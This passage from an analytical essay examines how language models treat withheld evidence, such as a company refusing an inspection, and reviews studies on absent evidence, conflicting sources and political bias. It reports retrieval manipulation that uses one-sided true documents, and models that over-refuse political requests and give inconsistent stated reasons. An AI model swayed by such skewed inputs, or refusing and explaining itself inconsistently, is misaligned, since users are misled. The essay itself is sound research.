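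There seems to be no systematic dataset of what inspection refusals hid across disputes. Some regulators keep partial records. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes a list of foreign food companies that refused its inspectors and holds their products at the border, but the list doesn't show what the inspectors would have found. The study of psychologists' raw data by Wicherts and colleagues comes closer to such a dataset because it covered both authors who shared their data and authors who didn't, but it was very small.

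A useful dataset would need to contain:

- every request for access in some defined group, including the requests that the party granted;
- the exact terms of each request, the reason for any refusal, and the party's usual policy;
- the truth about the disputed point, which someone established in the same way for those who refused and those who agreed;
- the unresolved cases, with a note of why nobody could settle them.

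The third item is the difficult one. A regulator that can get warrants could manage it by choosing workplaces at random, asking each for permission to inspect, recording the answer, and then inspecting all of them anyway. It would have to keep the forced inspections secret at first, since a company that expects one has less reason to refuse.

The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If 24 of 30 dumpers and 28 of 70 clean companies refused inspection, as in the earlier example, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.8. That would be much better than guessing for factories of that kind, but we would learn little from it about how often an innocent government turns away investigators who suspect it of a massacre.

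## How present models treat missing and withheld evidence

To judge the factory's locked gate well, a language model has to notice that a test result is missing, distinguish "nobody has shown this" from "this is false", and doubt the company's unchecked statements without doubting everyone else's. Researchers tested these abilities separately in 2025 and 2026. Newer models have since replaced many of those they tested, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the exact scores.

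### Noticing what is absent

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some pieces deleted, and asked them which pieces were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored only about 70 out of 100, probably because a deletion leaves no text for the model to attend to. Models did much better when each gap contained a marker.

A newspaper line saying that the company turned the scientists away works like one of those markers. If no source mentions the refusal, the model has to identify a test that nobody ran, without a complete version of the record for comparison. This task is harder than the benchmark, and nobody yet knows whether newer models' step-by-step reasoning is enough for it.

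### Telling "unsupported" from "false"

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* included a test in which each of 300 claims was paired with evidence about other claims, so the correct response was always to abstain. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Of those 64 verdicts, 46 were "refuted".

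This is much better than in the political fact-checking study, where models seldom chose "not enough information". The verdicts weren't random, since 44 of the 64 matched the correct label. The models probably remembered the answer or judged the claim by how plausible it sounded.

A harder case is a claim that is mostly supported. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on claims whose most prominent part was true but which got a detail wrong. A model could catch the error only by combining several pieces of evidence. All eight models wrongly accepted these claims more often than ordinary false ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about scientific charts but only 61% of the harder ones.

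A model that checks only the main point would also repeat a press release about a clean "independent inspection" of the factory, even if another document showed that the company chose where to dig.

Instructing Gemini to be stricter didn't solve the problem. It rejected more of the bad claims but also more of the good ones, and its results were close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any instructions. Liu and his colleagues concluded that the two models differed in how readily they rejected claims, not in how well they reasoned.

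### Weighing sources that disagree

Large models can revise probabilities roughly correctly in response to ordinary testimony. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed models statements from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, over three rounds. Without instructions on how to revise their estimates, the larger models gave probabilities of guilt that correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule, while smaller models did worse.

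Models do less well when sources contradict each other. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that supporting evidence raised confidence in every model tested, but that conflicting evidence made models less sure of their answer without getting them to switch to the one it supported. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting documents. When one of the documents contained misinformation, the best model, GPT-5, chose the right answer 62% of the time. When the documents contained reasoning that led to different conclusions, no model scored above 44%.

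Yang, Liu and colleagues also found that models rely more on whatever comes first. In one kind of conflict, the first document accounted for 69% of the evidence's influence on what a small Llama model wrote. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no significant effect of order when 13 models summarised political news, but they measured the political balance of the summaries, not how much each document was used. A summary could be politically balanced and still omit the only line about a party's refusal to allow verification because that line came last.

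An inference from a refusal also depends on how informative the refusal is. The closest test is *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), in which a source suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and the prompt stated how often that source was right. The figures show how often each model switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
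| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The ideal row isn't obvious, because a model that is sure of its own answer can reasonably ignore even a good source. But Qwen followed a source equally often whether it was usually wrong or nearly always right. A model like that would probably treat a company's refusal the same way whether the company always refuses or normally allows verification.

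#### When one side supplies most of the documents

Blocking an inspection leaves a record full of the company's own statements, and models' answers reflect the balance of views in the documents they retrieve. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection that four models searched to answer 210 controversial questions. When the added documents made up about 19% of the relevant ones, all four models' answers shifted towards the side those documents favoured, and the shift grew as the share rose. Fact-checking would not have caught this, because the documents were true.

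As a remedy, they tested a filter that passes on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average answer 0.11 to 0.35 closer to the middle of a scale from −1 to +1. The approach suits questions with no accepted answer, but a factual dispute usually has one. If investigators had traced the solvent to the factory's drain, giving two of the five places to the company's denials would create a false balance. The filter also can't retrieve the report that the scientists never wrote.

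### Trusting whatever sounds methodical

In the most relevant experiment, Pradhan and Goley (*Trust, but Don't Verify*, June 2026) ran more than a million trials on six models to test whether the models check the quality of evidence or only its style. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate.

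One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers changed only how that source presented its figure. It might give the bare number, describe a sensible method with valid statistics, or describe the same method with statistics that were impossible. In one example, the analyst claimed to know a retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points either way, from a study far too small for that precision. They measured the source's influence like this:

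influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (source's figure − others' average)

An influence score of 0 means the model ignored the source, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. In one trial, the lone analyst said 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's precision was "suspicious" and that "something seems off", but it settled on 52–55%, which is an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91.

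When they saw the claim alone, all six models caught the impossible precision at least 95% of the time, although they nearly always missed a subtler error in the marketing scenario. In the thread, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, models chose the one with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when that source gave only a bare number. Technical jargon from the wrong field, by contrast, added hardly any influence.

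Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of two of the models. The classifiers could distinguish a sensible method from a bogus one while a model was combining sources, even in a subject they had not been trained on. They could distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones only when the model was reading a claim alone.

Three instructions were then tested. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. The table shows the source's average influence with no instruction, with an instruction to verify the statistics, and with a checklist naming the exact errors to look for.

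| Model | Impossible statistics: none / verify / checklist | Valid statistics: none / verify / checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.55 / 0.81 |
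| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result "blanket skepticism", which mostly fits how the models responded to the instruction to verify. Sonnet's trust in valid statistics, for example, fell as much as its trust in impossible ones. Only Opus's trust fell far more for impossible statistics than for valid ones.

The phrase seems too strong for the checklist. The checklist widened the gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and GPT-5.4 gave the valid ones only slightly less weight. But such a checklist requires someone to know the error beforehand, and two models gave impossible statistics more weight with it than before.

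None of the sources in this experiment refused an inspection, so applying its results to the factory requires some extrapolation. The company can publish a statement from its own laboratory with sample counts, detection limits and margins of error, while letting nobody in to check them. The residents can say only that the river smells. If models respond to the style of evidence, they will give the company's statement too much weight. An instruction to "be sceptical of parties that block verification" might make a model give less weight to the residents' account too.

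### Failed checks and suspected motives

Models react strongly when a check fails. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten models each acted for an inventor trying to sell an idea. Some prompts said the talks were taking place inside secure hardware that would delete everything if there was no deal, which would make it safe to describe the invention fully. Some also included an attestation, a certificate from the hardware confirming that the right program was running. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it gave away.

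| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The setting is not secure | 0.30 |
| The setting is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The setting is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| The setting is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

Compared with an unproved claim of security, a failed attestation led all ten models to disclose less. A passed attestation led seven to disclose more, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less. If disclosure reflects a belief about security, disclosing less after either result breaks the rule that consent must count in a party's favour if refusal counts against it. Perhaps any mention of a check made these three models disclose less.

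The experiment measured what models revealed rather than what they believed, and an agent guarding a valuable secret has good reason to overreact to bad news. A failed check also differs from a refused one, because somebody ran it and got a result. Still, a summariser with the same habit would judge the company harshly for refusing a check and give it little credit for allowing one.

Models may also make the opposite error. Drawing an adverse inference from a refusal requires some willingness to suspect that a party is hiding something. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models rated a whistleblower's self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. People may be too cynical, so their ratings can't be treated as the correct answer. But if models are as charitable to companies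 that turn inspectors away, they will underestimate how often companies do so to hide something.

### Whether models treat the parties alike

A refusal to allow verification should count equally whoever makes it, unless the parties differ in how often they refuse for innocent reasons. The largest recent test of how models treat different governments is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven requests to ten models in March 2026 and collected 13,524 responses. Half the requests were about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and half were about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

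When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive governments and 14% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% of the time, respectively, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The stated reasons were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it could not make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it made one against Donald Trump all five times.

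None of the seven requests asked whether a disputed event had happened. A model can refuse to write a protest flyer or mock the King of Thailand and still judge accurately what the government did. When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but often because protesters there might be arrested.

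Censorship can make models give wrong answers as well as refuse, and Pan and Xu (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American ones refused less than 3%. Rates of completely wrong answers differed less, at 8–22% for the Chinese models and 6–10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

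Refusals were also the main reason that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time in an August 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). Ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. The language of the question matters as well. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an earlier audit, found that 11 leading tools repeated such claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, because they drew on different sources. A government that keeps investigators out and controls the press in its own language can therefore influence even a model built abroad.

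Models do not simply favour the country that made them. *Do language models favor their home countries?* asked four models to rate six world leaders. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above him. The French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did. GPT and DeepSeek agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated well, which is more worrying for a summariser. The effect was weaker for hostile falsehoods, partly because the models often declined to repeat attacks on anyone.

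More recent results are better. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The American broadcaster NPR wrote the 30 questions with NewsGuard, using stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. This shows that chatbots can cope with fresh propaganda, at least when the story is known to be false, but nobody can establish that a story is false when the inspection needed to check it is blocked.

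Training can make a model more even-handed. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models for the same kind of text about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and scored how evenly they treated the pair. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers. Its score for even framing rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%. The best model without this training, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%.

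The same method could teach a model to treat refusals consistently, provided the pairs matched in evidence as well as politics. If one government admitted inspectors and the other refused them, rewarding equally favourable summaries of the two would train the model to ignore the refusal.

### An experiment on the refusal itself

No published study seems to change only whether a party blocked an inspection and measure what a model then concludes. Adverse inference appears in *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark on Singapore law. In one example, a wife failed to disclose her bank statements during a divorce, and the judge inferred that the account held savings and moved 5% of the couple's assets to the husband. But the benchmark tests whether a model can find the right precedent, and the model doesn't have to draw the inference because the judge already has.

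The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers would write perhaps 40 short disputes like the factory's, each as a bundle of news reports and statements. They would use invented companies, so that no model could remember the answer, and change only the lines about access. In one version, the documents would also state how often clean and guilty companies refuse such requests, which gives every case a correct answer. With the figures used earlier for the factory, the answers would be:

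| What the documents say about access | Correct chance of dumping |
|---|---|
| Nobody has asked for access | 30% |
| The company has agreed, and the results are not in yet | 12.5% |
| The company has refused, as 40% of clean companies do | 46% |
| The company has refused, as 85% of clean companies like it do | 32% |
| The company has refused, as only 5% of clean companies like it do | 85% |
| A flood has closed the site to everyone | 30% |

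A model that answered 46% to all three refusals would be reacting to the word "refused" and not to what the refusal shows. A second version without the stated rates would have no exact answer, but consent should still give the lowest probability and refusal the highest, while the flood should change almost nothing.

The researchers would then swap the parties' identities, making the company Swiss in one copy and Chinese in another, or replacing it with a government. A model might reasonably start with different suspicions, so they would compare the likelihood ratios implied by its answers. Suppose a refusal raises the model's suspicion from 20% to 33% for the Swiss company and from 40% to 73% for the Chinese one. The odds have doubled in the first case and quadrupled in the second. If the documents gave the same refusal rates for both companies, the model is treating identical refusals differently.

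In some of the disputes, the accusers should be the ones who block verification. For example, residents might say that solvent has reached their wells but refuse to let a neutral laboratory test the water. Their refusal should lower the model's probability that the accusation is true. A model that raises it has learned to distrust companies rather than to draw adverse inferences.

The models' wording should be scored separately from their probability estimates. Each model would write an ordinary summary of the same documents in a separate conversation, because asking for a number might change the prose. Raters who didn't know which version the model had seen would record whether the summary mentioned the refusal, gave the company's reason, said "no evidence of solvent" without adding that nobody could look, or used words such as "concealed". Other people would read only the summary and estimate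 the chance of dumping. If the model correctly calculated 46% but its readers estimated 75%, the wording would be at fault.

Researchers would have to randomise the order of the documents, because there is evidence that models favour what comes first. With four access conditions (no request, consent, refusal and the flood), two identities and ten repeats, 40 disputes would need 3,200 answers per model for the probabilities and as many again for the summaries. Invented disputes can't show how a model handles a famous case when its training data already contains many opinions about it. To test that, researchers could edit the access details in documents from real disputes, including some that began before the model's training data ended and some that began afterwards.

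## Whether a model should ignore, report or infer

The published rules for AI models don't seem to mention parties that block verification. A developer deciding how a model should describe the factory's locked gate would probably start with the several passages on closely related issues.

### What the developers have written

The most detailed guidance is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks models to take an objective point of view by default. Where people disagree, the model should give each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict in the factory case, because a company that keeps scientists out and issues weekly press releases can make its own view look widely accepted.

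OpenAI also says a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth." If a user has read that no test ever found solvent on the site, learning that the company turned the testers away would probably change their view. A model that knew this and deliberately left it out would break the rule. It could leave out a refusal that proves nothing without breaking the rule.

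In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and states as fact that China heavily censors discussion of them. One of the rejected answers covers only the square's monuments and parades. The approved answer reports China's obstruction without drawing any conclusion from it. No inference is needed, because there is plenty of other evidence of the massacre.

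In the second sample, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer relays press reports, suggests a further reason with the word "might", and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the reason as fact and one that dismisses the question as speculation. So a model may reason beyond what its sources establish if it hedges. By default it should hedge in ordinary words, so it could write "somewhat more likely" in a summary but should give "46%" only if the user asks for a number.

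OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did the factory poison the river?" has an unsupported premise, and the factory's refusal to allow an inspection doesn't support it. The October revision reorganised the rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and a blocked inspection is one of those.

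The October text keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess one from what it thinks they want to hear. A campaigner and the company's press officer should therefore get the same account of the gate.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document.

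In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that secrecy is often, though not always, a sign of an unfair process. That looks more like a rule of inference, but it comes from a passage about judging whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately. If Claude is too suspicious there, it declines to help with something harmless, whereas in the factory dispute the same suspicion would lead it to make a claim about what the company did. A company can also run an unfair process without having contaminated the soil with solvent.

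### Encyclopedias, newsrooms and governments

OpenAI's idea of objectivity closely resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence there. Another Wikipedia rule forbids editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. An editor could write that the company refused to allow sampling if a newspaper had reported it, but could not add that the refusal makes dumping more likely unless a reliable source had drawn that conclusion.

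This rule makes sense for anonymous volunteers, who have no good way to settle whose reasoning is sound. It suits a chatbot less well, because a user can ask it how it reached a conclusion and argue with it. Reporting in proportion to the record is also a problem, because a blocked inspection leaves less evidence in that record.

When reporters can't check a claim, they often write that it "could not be independently verified." The phrase is true but vague, because it covers a reporter who ran out of time, a battlefield too dangerous to enter, and a company that locked its gate. It also makes whoever made the claim look unreliable, even when the other side prevented the check. Some newsrooms add the cause. During the war in Gaza, BBC reports often explained that Israel did not let foreign journalists enter independently. (Israel cited the safety of the journalists and its soldiers.) Readers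 of such reports know who is preventing the check and can decide what to infer from it.

A US executive order of July 2025 set out two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers. A model that reported that a party had blocked verification would clearly comply. Whether an adverse inference would comply probably depends on consistency, because a model that held refusals against one government but not another, on the same evidence, would look partisan.

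The US Federal Trade Commission published a proposed policy statement on AI in July 2026. A December 2025 executive order had asked it to explain when state laws that make models alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The commission has long held that an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Applying this standard to a chatbot's summary of a pollution dispute would be a stretch, though perhaps less so if its seller advertised the chatbot as a neutral guide to the news.

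### The case for ignoring a refusal

Leaving refusals out of summaries would protect parties from accusers who demand access no sensible party would grant. Suppose an anonymous account accuses a women's shelter of inventing its figures and demands to see the residents' files. The shelter will refuse, as it should, and if a summary mentions the refusal, the accuser can quote the summary.

Some rights would offer little protection if using them counted as evidence against the person who used them. In *United States v. Prescott* (1978), a woman had refused to let officers search her home without a warrant, and an American appeals court held that prosecutors could not use her refusal as evidence of her guilt. Most American courts protect claims of privilege from adverse inferences for a similar reason.

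The company also doesn't get a hearing before the model draws an inference. It may have explained its refusal in a letter to the university that no newspaper printed. A judge would normally read that letter before holding the refusal against the company, but a model that has only the press coverage has no evidence that the letter exists.

These are good reasons to leave out some refusals, but not all of them. Nearly every honest shelter would refuse to open its files, so the refusal is almost no evidence and can be left out. A soil sample contains no private information, so privacy is no reason to leave out a refusal to provide one. As for the unprinted letter, the model can truthfully say that it found no explanation, which invites the company to give one.

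To be consistent, a model that leaves out a company's refusal to allow testing would also have to leave out the sentence "no independent test has confirmed the claim." That sentence is true partly because the company kept testers out, and it helps the company. Without it, the summary would contain only an accusation and a denial.

### The case for reporting it

Reporting a company's refusal requires much less knowledge than drawing an inference from it. The model has to establish that somebody asked for access and that the company said no, but it doesn't have to estimate how often innocent companies refuse. Readers who know the industry can apply their own estimate. If the report is wrong, the company can correct it by producing the letter granting access, but it is hard to correct a claim about what a refusal probably means.

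Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, make a more ambitious case for leaving the judgment to readers. They studied how Wikipedia's language editions describe three contested events in Romanian history. For the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles had 119 citations in total, only two of which appeared in more than one edition. They classed 91% of the Romanian article's citations as favouring the Romanian side. The Hungarian article was balanced, with 23% favouring Romania and 25% favouring Hungary.

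They then tested whether a language model could write a neutral summary of a different event, a night attack by Vlad the Impaler on the Ottoman army in 1462. Romanian and Turkish articles disagree about whether the attack succeeded. A model extracted the claims from each article and matched those that conflicted. It then wrote summaries under four instructions, and a separate model scored them from 0 to 1.

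| Instruction | Neutrality | Preserving the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain instruction scored badly because the model often picked one side's version. Creanga and colleagues conclude that a model should act "as a mediator rather than a judge."

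The perfect score shows that the model can follow the instruction, not that readers end up better informed. The paper defines a neutral summary as one that attributes each claim to its own tradition without endorsing either, and the winning instruction asks for almost exactly that. A model that picked the better-supported version of the battle would also have lost marks.

Both sides' articles were also open for anyone to read, so nobody was blocking verification. The method would probably miss a refusal if there were one, because it detects only conflicting claims, and the residents and the company agree that the gate is shut. It also misses what one side leaves out, since an omission gives it no claim to compare. In another part of the study, the Russian articles on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, hardly mentioned Soviet deportations until 2024.

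Creanga and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They distinguish disagreements about interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from contradictions about fact, and they warn that preserving a conflict can create false balance when one version is demonstrably false. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, they want a model to report both figures rather than the average. This is right but incomplete, because a reader will also want to know which figure to believe, and knowing who blocked access to the burial records would help.

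Another argument for reporting is that it protects human agency. In the October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what people really want and so "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment." That passage is about people's wishes, and applying it to facts seems a mistake. A doctor who hands over a blood result without explaining what it means does little to help the patient make an independent decision.

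### The case for inferring from it

If a company's refusal to allow an inspection gives the model grounds to think dumping is more likely, a summary that reports only the residents' claims and the company's denial creates a false balance and leaves out what people wanted to know when they asked what happened at the factory. It also rewards obstruction, because the company gets the same summary as a clean company that nobody asked to inspect.

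How much readers gain from the inference depends on the company. The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the factory dumps solvent, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many cases, so lower scores are better. The table applies it to the three companies from the earlier example, each of which had a 30% probability of dumping before it refused inspection.

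| Company | Correct figure | Error if the reader stays at 30% | Error at the correct figure | Error if the reader jumps to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 0.275 | 0.249 | 0.332 |
| Habitual refuser | 32% | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.401 |
| Normally opens its doors | 85% | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

When a company habitually refuses verification, ignoring the refusal adds almost no error, while crude suspicion nearly doubles the error. When a company normally allows verification, ignoring a refusal more than triples the error. For an ordinary company, which falls between these two, a correct inference reduces the error slightly, but an exaggerated one increases it by about twice that amount.

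The case for inferring is therefore strong when there is public evidence that the refusal is unusual for the company, and weak when nobody knows how the company normally behaves. Reporting has no score of its own here because its accuracy depends on what readers conclude from the report. If they all raise their estimate to 75%, then in two cases out of three they would have been better off not knowing about the gate.

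A model should also never give an inference in place of the report. Writing only "The factory probably dumps solvent" is worse than either policy alone, because readers can't see that the conclusion rests on a locked gate, so they can't discount it if they learn that the company locks its gate to everyone.

### Is a summary a verdict?

A summary that says "probably" differs from a court's verdict, though someone could object that it amounts to one against a company that never had a trial. The summary can state degrees of probability, while a verdict in Lord Hoffmann's scheme has only the values 0 and 1. It also binds nobody, whereas a verdict binds the parties, and it can be revised the next day if the company allows verification.

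The objection has more force when somebody uses the summary to make a decision. Suppose a bank has a model screen thousands of borrowers for environmental offences and answer yes or no for each. The model might round 61% up to yes, and the company would lose its loan without learning why. But the rounding causes this problem, and it would be just as bad if the 61% came from river samples. A model that ignored refusals would still have to round its estimates. The bank would do better to ask what the evidence is and set its own threshold.

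The choice between mediator and judge may also be too narrow. In its constitution, Anthropic compares Claude with a judge, a mediator and a civil servant, since all of them serve people who disagree deeply. The civil servant seems the best comparison for a summariser. An official who briefs a minister is expected to say how strong they think the evidence is, and the minister still decides.

### Does reporting a refusal already insinuate guilt?

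The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in the 1970s that people assume a speaker mentions things because they are relevant. Readers who learn that a company refused sampling will wonder why the summary mentions it, and the obvious explanation is that the company has something to hide. On this view, reporting the refusal without comment still implies an adverse inference, and is worse than stating one because it doesn't limit what readers conclude. Similarly, Wikipedia's style guide warns editors that verbs such as "admit" and "deny" can suggest guilt.

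This is partly right, but leaving out the refusal also suggests something. "No test has found solvent on the site" suggests that somebody looked. Every version of the factory summary will suggest something, so the sensible aim is to suggest roughly what the evidence supports. If a company turns away every visitor, reporting only that it refused suggests too much, and the summary should either mention the general policy or leave the refusal out.

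An explicit inference can even protect the company by giving a suspicious reader reason to stay well short of certainty. It is not known whether readers would heed it.

### One model and millions of readers

A model that misreads refusals repeats the mistake whenever anyone asks it to summarise a dispute, whereas a juror who misreads one harms a single defendant. Anthropic's constitution makes the general point that every copy of a model is the same, so its mistakes repeat and add up.

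Suppose 1,000 disputes each go to a different juror, who has a 10% chance of getting it badly wrong. About 100 will go wrong. If one model judges them all and has a 10% chance of a flaw that spoils every answer, the expected number of errors is still 100, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 1,000. That is arguably worse, because jurors' mistakes differ and other people can notice them. If reporters, insurers and regulators all consult the same flawed model, their agreement will look like confirmation. Some of them will publish its conclusion, and later models may then count the party's refusal as evidence again.

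Scale is a good reason for care, but it doesn't favour any of the three policies. A model that ignores every refusal also makes one choice a million times, and if that choice is wrong, every party that conceals something benefits. Models do have an advantage over jurors, because researchers can test a model on thousands of invented disputes before anyone relies on it, and correcting a flaw corrects it for everybody.

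The number of people a model speaks to should matter more when a mistake would harm someone who can't absorb the damage. A government accused of hiding a prison can respond through its foreign ministry, but a named shopkeeper may have no way to find out that a model is telling every customer an accusation against them is "probably" true, let alone reply. It seems reasonable for a model to report a private person's refusal only when it is clearly informative, and to be even more reluctant to draw an inference from it.

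### Does inference favour parties who can stage openness?

One objection to adverse inferences is that a summariser that rewards openness and penalises refusal will penalise parties for being poor. A multinational can pay a well-known auditor, build a visitor centre and invite reporters to lunch, while a workshop with four employees may refuse university scientists because it can't spare anyone to show them round.

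A careful inference counts a refusal less heavily against a small workshop than against a large company. Suppose that 60% of clean small workshops would refuse but only 20% of clean large companies would, and that the wish to hide something affects both as it did in the earlier example. A refusal then raises the chance of dumping from 30% to 38% for the workshop and to 61% for the large company. A summariser would be unfair to the workshop only if it used one rate for everybody. It would then give both 46%, which is also too lenient on the large company.

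The objection still has some force in practice. A company should get no credit for a tour on which it chooses where the visitors dig, because a guilty company would gladly host one too. But a summariser has to recognise that such a tour is staged. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested gave too much weight to anything that sounded methodical, as an auditor's glossy report does. The other policies have this problem too. A model that only reports would still mention "three independent inspections", and one that ignores refusals would still find the auditor's report in its search results. The remedy is to check who set the terms of the inspection, which a model can do under any of the three policies.

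### Is punishment ever a summariser's business?

One argument for drawing adverse inferences is that they encourage disclosure. In the model of 120 companies discussed earlier, every company with evidence disclosed it when the summariser assumed the worst about silence. American trade officials openly use adverse inferences to get answers from exporters. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could put similar pressure on polluters and governments that no court can reach, and the public would know more as a result.

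But the trade officials act under a statute, warn the exporters, and have to defend their decisions before a court. A chatbot's maker has no such mandate, and OpenAI disclaims one in the 2025 text, which describes the assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it." A penalty built into a summary is also a false statement to the user. If the evidence supports 46% and the model implies 75% to punish companies for not disclosing, it misleads the user to influence someone else. Accurate inference also gets more companies to disclose, so it already brings some of the benefit.

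Users can impose their own penalties. A supermarket may decide to buy only from factories that admit its inspectors, and it can reasonably ask a model to remove any that refuse from its list of suppliers. The supermarket is free to choose its suppliers, and it doesn't need to believe that every factory it removes is guilty. The model should record the reason as "refused inspection", not "pollutes rivers", because other people may read the record.

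Obstruction can also be wrong in itself, and a summary may say so when someone with the authority to decide has ruled that it was, as the European Court of Human Rights did with Russia. If a regulator fines the factory for turning away inspectors it was legally required to admit, the summary should include the fine as a fact about the refusal and treat the contents of the soil as unknown until someone tests it.

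## A procedure for weighing and wording a refusal

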